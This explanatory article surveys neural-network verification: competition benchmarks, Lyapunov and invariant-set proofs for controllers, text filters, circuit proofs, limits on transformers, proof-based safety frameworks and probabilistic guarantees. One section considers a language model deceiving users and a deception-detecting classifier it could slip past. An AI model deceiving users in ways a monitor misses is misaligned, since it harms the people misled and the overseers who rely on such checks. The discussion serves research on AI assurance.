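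*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, examines how such proofs could support the approval of machine-learned components. Collins's benchmark proposal cites it for the view that checking a trained model's correctness and robustness is crucial to showing that the model has no unintended functions. Proofs around a few dozen test points support the claim of no unintended functions only near those points. The if-then properties come closer to what a regulator needs, because they cover whole ranges of operating conditions.

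The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a grid and proposes 845 boxes, each with a confidence score and a class. The property requires that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 8. The designers had trained the network adversarially with L1 regularisation, which made networks much faster to verify in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. The property does not forbid boxes around objects that aren't there, so a car with this detector could still brake unnecessarily.

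The power-grid networks, with up to 680,000 parameters, predict generator settings from the demand at each point of the grid. The verifier must show that the predictions violate physical and operating limits by no more than a tolerance. The formulas for the violations contain sines and cosines, which the older specification format could not express, so the designers built the formulas into the network. They acknowledge that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. A proof may therefore cover cases that cannot occur.

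Parameter count is a poor guide to which of these problems are feasible. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with time limits averaging 20 minutes, though some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. On binarized traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters, it found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

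### Controllers with stability and invariance proofs

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. Together with a model of the machine, it defines a function g that gives the next state from the current state x. To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The condition is that every step removes at least a fixed fraction κ of this energy:

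V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

If g(x) = 0.5x and V(x) = x², V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the condition holds for any κ up to 0.75. For a neural controller, V is often a neural network too. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the machine model and V into a single function that α,β-CROWN can bound. For every state in a box with V below a chosen level, the verifier checks that V falls and that the next state stays in the box. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts from such a state converges to the target.

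At the target, both sides of the condition are zero, so even a small relaxation gap prevents a proof. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. If they leave out the neighbourhood, the proof shows that the machine gets and stays close to the target, but not that it settles exactly on it.

In the quadrotor benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, and no other verifier produced a proof. The benchmark uses a small ReLU network to imitate a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, so the proofs don't account for differences between this network and a real quadrotor. Li and colleagues give a version of the theorem that covers disturbances of limited size, such as wind. For this version, the verifier treats the disturbance as an additional input, which enlarges the region it has to search.

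The safety certificates in the competition use networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and cover the whole state space of simple machines with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances. On a separate cruise-control benchmark of 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one instance, which their rules allow when a violation is as small as a rounding error.

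In many of these problems, designers can adjust the controller and V together until a proof succeeds, but a regulator who receives a finished controller can't do that. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case by searching for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside. If the set contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it is safe.

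α,β-CROWN can check whether one step maps a box of states into itself, but few systems have an invariant box. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks its distance from the origin by 10 percent. A circle around the origin is invariant. The square from −1 to 1 in both directions is not, because its corner at (1, 1) moves to a point about 1.27 from the origin along one axis, outside the square. Song and colleagues train an invertible neural network that distorts the state space until a box becomes invariant in the new coordinates. α,β-CROWN then verifies the box, and the inverse network turns it into a curved invariant set in the original space.

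The method found an invariant set for all 45 test systems. A baseline adapted from a method that trains the controller and V together found none, and was slower on 40 of the 45. The proof assumes that the equations for the machine are right and that the machine starts inside the set.

### Text filters on top of a language model

The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots that must say they are machines when asked, and chatbots that must not give harmful medical advice. Its designers verify a small classifier, with 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, rather than the chatbot itself. They use Sentence-BERT, a language model, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the classifier takes 30 such numbers as input. One version of the classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other medical queries.

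For each sentence, the designers generate variants with typing errors, changed words and different phrasing. They draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the classifier must give the right class everywhere in the box. The classifiers have so few units that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could decide all 1,080 instances with 20 seconds for each. The verifiers found counterexamples in 61 percent of the instances, even though the designers had trained the classifiers adversarially on such boxes.

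Neither a proof nor a counterexample translates directly into a statement about text. A new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The proof also does not cover the language model that computes the embeddings. Even a perfect classifier would guarantee only that the system recognises the question, not that the chatbot then answers it honestly.

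### Guarantees for circuits found inside networks

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of it that produces a particular behaviour on its own. They usually test a circuit on sample inputs, after fixing the rest of the network at constant values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit matches the full network on a whole region:

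difference between circuit output and network output ≤ δ for every input in the region.

A verifier normally handles one network, so the method places a copy of the circuit beside the original network and feeds both the same input. The verifier can then bound the difference between their outputs as it would any other output. A second kind of proof lets the values outside the circuit be any that the network could produce there, instead of fixing them.

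To find a small circuit, a search removes components and uses the verifier to check each time whether the rest still matches. The number of queries depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 1,000 components and the limit of 45 seconds per query, a binary search takes about ten queries, or at most about 8 minutes, but only guarantees that at least one component is indispensable. One pass over all components takes up to 12.5 hours. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million queries, or more than a year if each query runs to the time limit.

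Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest. Two components can cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone breaks the match while removing both preserves it.

Verification is feasible for the small vision models in the study, where 1 to 5 percent of the runs in the main results timed out. When a query times out, a cautious search has to keep the component, so slow verification would lead to larger circuits. The proof establishes only that the circuit computes nearly the same outputs as the full model, and a person still has to work out what the circuit does.

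### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each part of the input use information from the others. The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers removed images if an attack could change the classification or a single bounding pass could prove robustness. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the remaining 200 images within 100 seconds each.

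Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. The organisers accepted them, but few if any of these instances have known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU unit because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If each quantity lies between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when both are zero, although the true product is 0. Splitting each range in half reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25 but creates four subproblems.

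The computation needed for the first bounding pass also grows quickly, because every hidden unit needs its own backward pass through the layers below it. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 units for every token (a word or part of a word). A text of 100 tokens therefore has 3.7 million units, and bounding them all takes about as much computation as 1.8 million evaluations of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 49,152 units per token, so the same text would take the equivalent of about 240 million evaluations. These counts leave out the attention scores and any splitting. Plain interval bounds take the equivalent of only a few evaluations but become very loose in deep networks.

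Published proofs for text therefore concern smaller models and narrow properties. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes to prove that transformers classifying short texts keep their answer when any word may be replaced by a synonym. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) targets large GPT models, and its subtitle presents it as a step towards an "abstract domain", a family of shapes that enclose everything each layer can compute. A method that only computes such enclosures is incomplete.

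Even a large network is manageable when it has few inputs. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance of a car in the generated picture. Some of these combined networks contain a vision transformer, and they have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The two best verifiers settled 20 of 21 instances.

### The problem of stating the property

Every property above consists of a region of inputs and an arithmetic condition on outputs. Nobody knows how to write either part as a formula for "the model does not deceive its users", so a faster verifier would not make that property verifiable. The region would have to contain every conversation the model might have, which no radius around an example can describe. The condition would have to compare an answer with what the model represents as true and with what the user will conclude from it.

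An engineer can replace the property with one that a verifier accepts. For instance, if a small classifier had been trained to detect deception from the model's internal values, the verifier could prove that the classifier's score stays low over a region. The proof would cover only the score, so the model could still deceive users in ways the classifier misses. The safeNLP benchmark similarly reduces honesty about being a machine to recognising a question.

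Some everyday properties, such as "the network judges distance correctly in all lighting conditions", can be made precise by defining them over inputs other than pixels. In the benchmark with the image generator, the inputs are the car's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so a small box covers many realistic pictures. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so its relevance depends on how well the generator represents the world.

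The size of the region being verified also affects whether verification finishes in time. In an indoor robotics benchmark, the best verifiers proved robustness to camera movement in 93 of 100 instances, but the movements were tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the competition's format for writing properties supports nonlinear conditions and several networks in one property. This makes it easier to compare two models or two runs of the same model, but a property still has to be a formula over inputs and outputs.

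### The case for proof-based safety and objections to it

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests can't provide enough assurance for AI systems that could do great harm. They propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

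The quadrotor proofs have this form on a small scale. The network that imitates the machine is the world model, the Lyapunov condition is the specification and α,β-CROWN is the verifier. A large language model could write a small controller or a plan, and the verifier would check only that, so the framework doesn't require a proof about every weight of the language model. This would avoid most of the running-time problem, since small controllers take seconds or minutes to verify.

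Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world can only cover a rough approximation of it, over short periods. He adds that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of how the human body responds to it.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. To address this, they propose that the model can include uncertainty about itself, and that the guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. This works well for a quadrotor, because engineers can measure how far the real machine departs from the model and add that error as a disturbance. It is much less convincing for the effects of a conversation or a molecule, where nobody can put a trustworthy limit on the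 model's error. The framework therefore looks most promising for machines with well-understood physics.

The proof also has to be trustworthy. On safeNLP, the organisers recorded 86 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. A safety case would benefit more from such proofs than from faster verification.

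### Cheaper guarantees

Probabilistic methods avoid the exponential search by giving up certainty, and some scale to networks far too large for complete verifiers. They differ in what the probability refers to.

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier by a vote. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, the vote can't change within a distance of

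σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 0.58. It is the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, it guarantees a radius of only about 2.7/255 if every pixel may change.

The method uses the classifier as a black box, so it works for any architecture. Its running time depends on the number of noisy evaluations, often tens of thousands per input. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because sampling only estimates p. The noise also tends to lower accuracy.

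Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It computes an error score for each held-out example and picks a threshold from the sorted scores. With 99 held-out examples, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold gives sets that contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. This takes almost no extra computation. The 90 percent is an average over new inputs that resemble the held-out ones, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input, and it no longer applies if an attacker chooses the inputs.

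*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method that is closer to a complete verifier. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the region, takes the range of each hidden unit from the observed values, and then computes linear bounds in the usual way. Sampled ranges are much tighter than computed ones. In the paper's example network, the interval bounds on the output are −56 and 32, while the true range is −33 to about 19.

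A sampled range can be narrower than the true one, which may make the bound invalid. Wilks showed that if n inputs are sampled at random, the chance that more than a fraction 1 − R of the region gives values below the sampled minimum is at most Rⁿ. With 459 samples, one can be 99 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the region gives values below that minimum. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory to limit how far the missed values can lie beyond the sampled range. With at least 99 percent confidence, their method certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did. It also gave answers on competition instances that complete verifiers had not solved.

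They argue that worst-case verification can be too strict, because a single violating input invalidates a whole region even if that input would almost never occur. That is reasonable for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but a small probability offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose the margin on a CIFAR-10 image falls by the sum of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who changes each value by ε lowers the margin by 3,072ε. If the changes are instead independent and uniformly random between -ε and ε, their sum has a standard deviation of 32ε, so even a million samples would rarely lower the margin by much more than 160ε, about 5 percent of what the attacker achieves.

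SobolBox's competition results offer a small test of sampling in practice. The tool samples the region, refines the most extreme points and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The organisers accepted 204 of its proofs and rejected two answers. All but one of the accepted proofs concern networks with at most five inputs, where samples can cover the region densely. SobolBox proved nothing about the text filters, which have 30 inputs.

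### Training for verifiability

Controllers offer the strongest argument for choosing a training method that makes verification easier. A common approach, counterexample-guided synthesis, searches for states that violate the property and adds them to the training data. Li and colleagues instead use certified training, dividing the state space into boxes and splitting a box further when training fails to make its lower bound positive. On the quadrotor, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

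Such a controller can't be used without the proof, and the property covers every state in which the machine will operate, so training on the property also improves what the designer cares about. A small filter in front of a larger system is similar. The choice is harder for image classifiers, since certified training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and the proof covers only small changes around each image. Certified training makes sense there if attacks are a realistic danger and someone will act on the verification result. Developers of a general language model would first need a property worth training on.

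Developers can also choose an architecture that leaves less to verify, such as one with a small verified controller network between a large model and the machine it directs. This can preserve the large model's accuracy, because only the controller needs bounds tight enough for a proof. The guarantee then covers the actions the controller permits, but not why the large model requested them.

### Updates and existing proofs

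A proof applies to one exact set of weights, and retraining invalidates it even if accuracy stays the same. Small changes may leave enough margin to save it. Suppose the last layer computes the margin as a weighted sum of hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, and the old proof puts upper limits H₁, H₂ and so on on them. If no weight in this sum changes by more than δ, the margin falls by at most

δ(H₁ + H₂ + …).

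With 100 units whose outputs never exceed 2 and a δ of 0.0005, a proof's lower bound falls by at most 0.1, so a proof with a lower bound of 0.2 still holds. If earlier layers change, the errors pass through all the later layers, and the limit on this drop soon becomes too loose.

When the margin isn't large enough, a verifier can still start from the final subproblems of the old search instead of the whole region, because the splits that worked before are likely to work on a slightly different network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports an average speed-up of 2.4 times from this method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The updates were small, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits. After full retraining, the old splits may be of little use, and the developer has to allow time for a complete new run.

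An update elsewhere in the system can also make a proof irrelevant without invalidating it. If a developer replaces the language model that computes the embeddings for a text filter, the filter's weights don't change and the proof about its box still holds. But the same sentences now have different embeddings, which may lie outside that box, so the developer has to compute new boxes and verify the filter again. A controller also has to be verified again when the machine changes, for instance when a quadrotor carries a heavier load than the one in the dynamics model.
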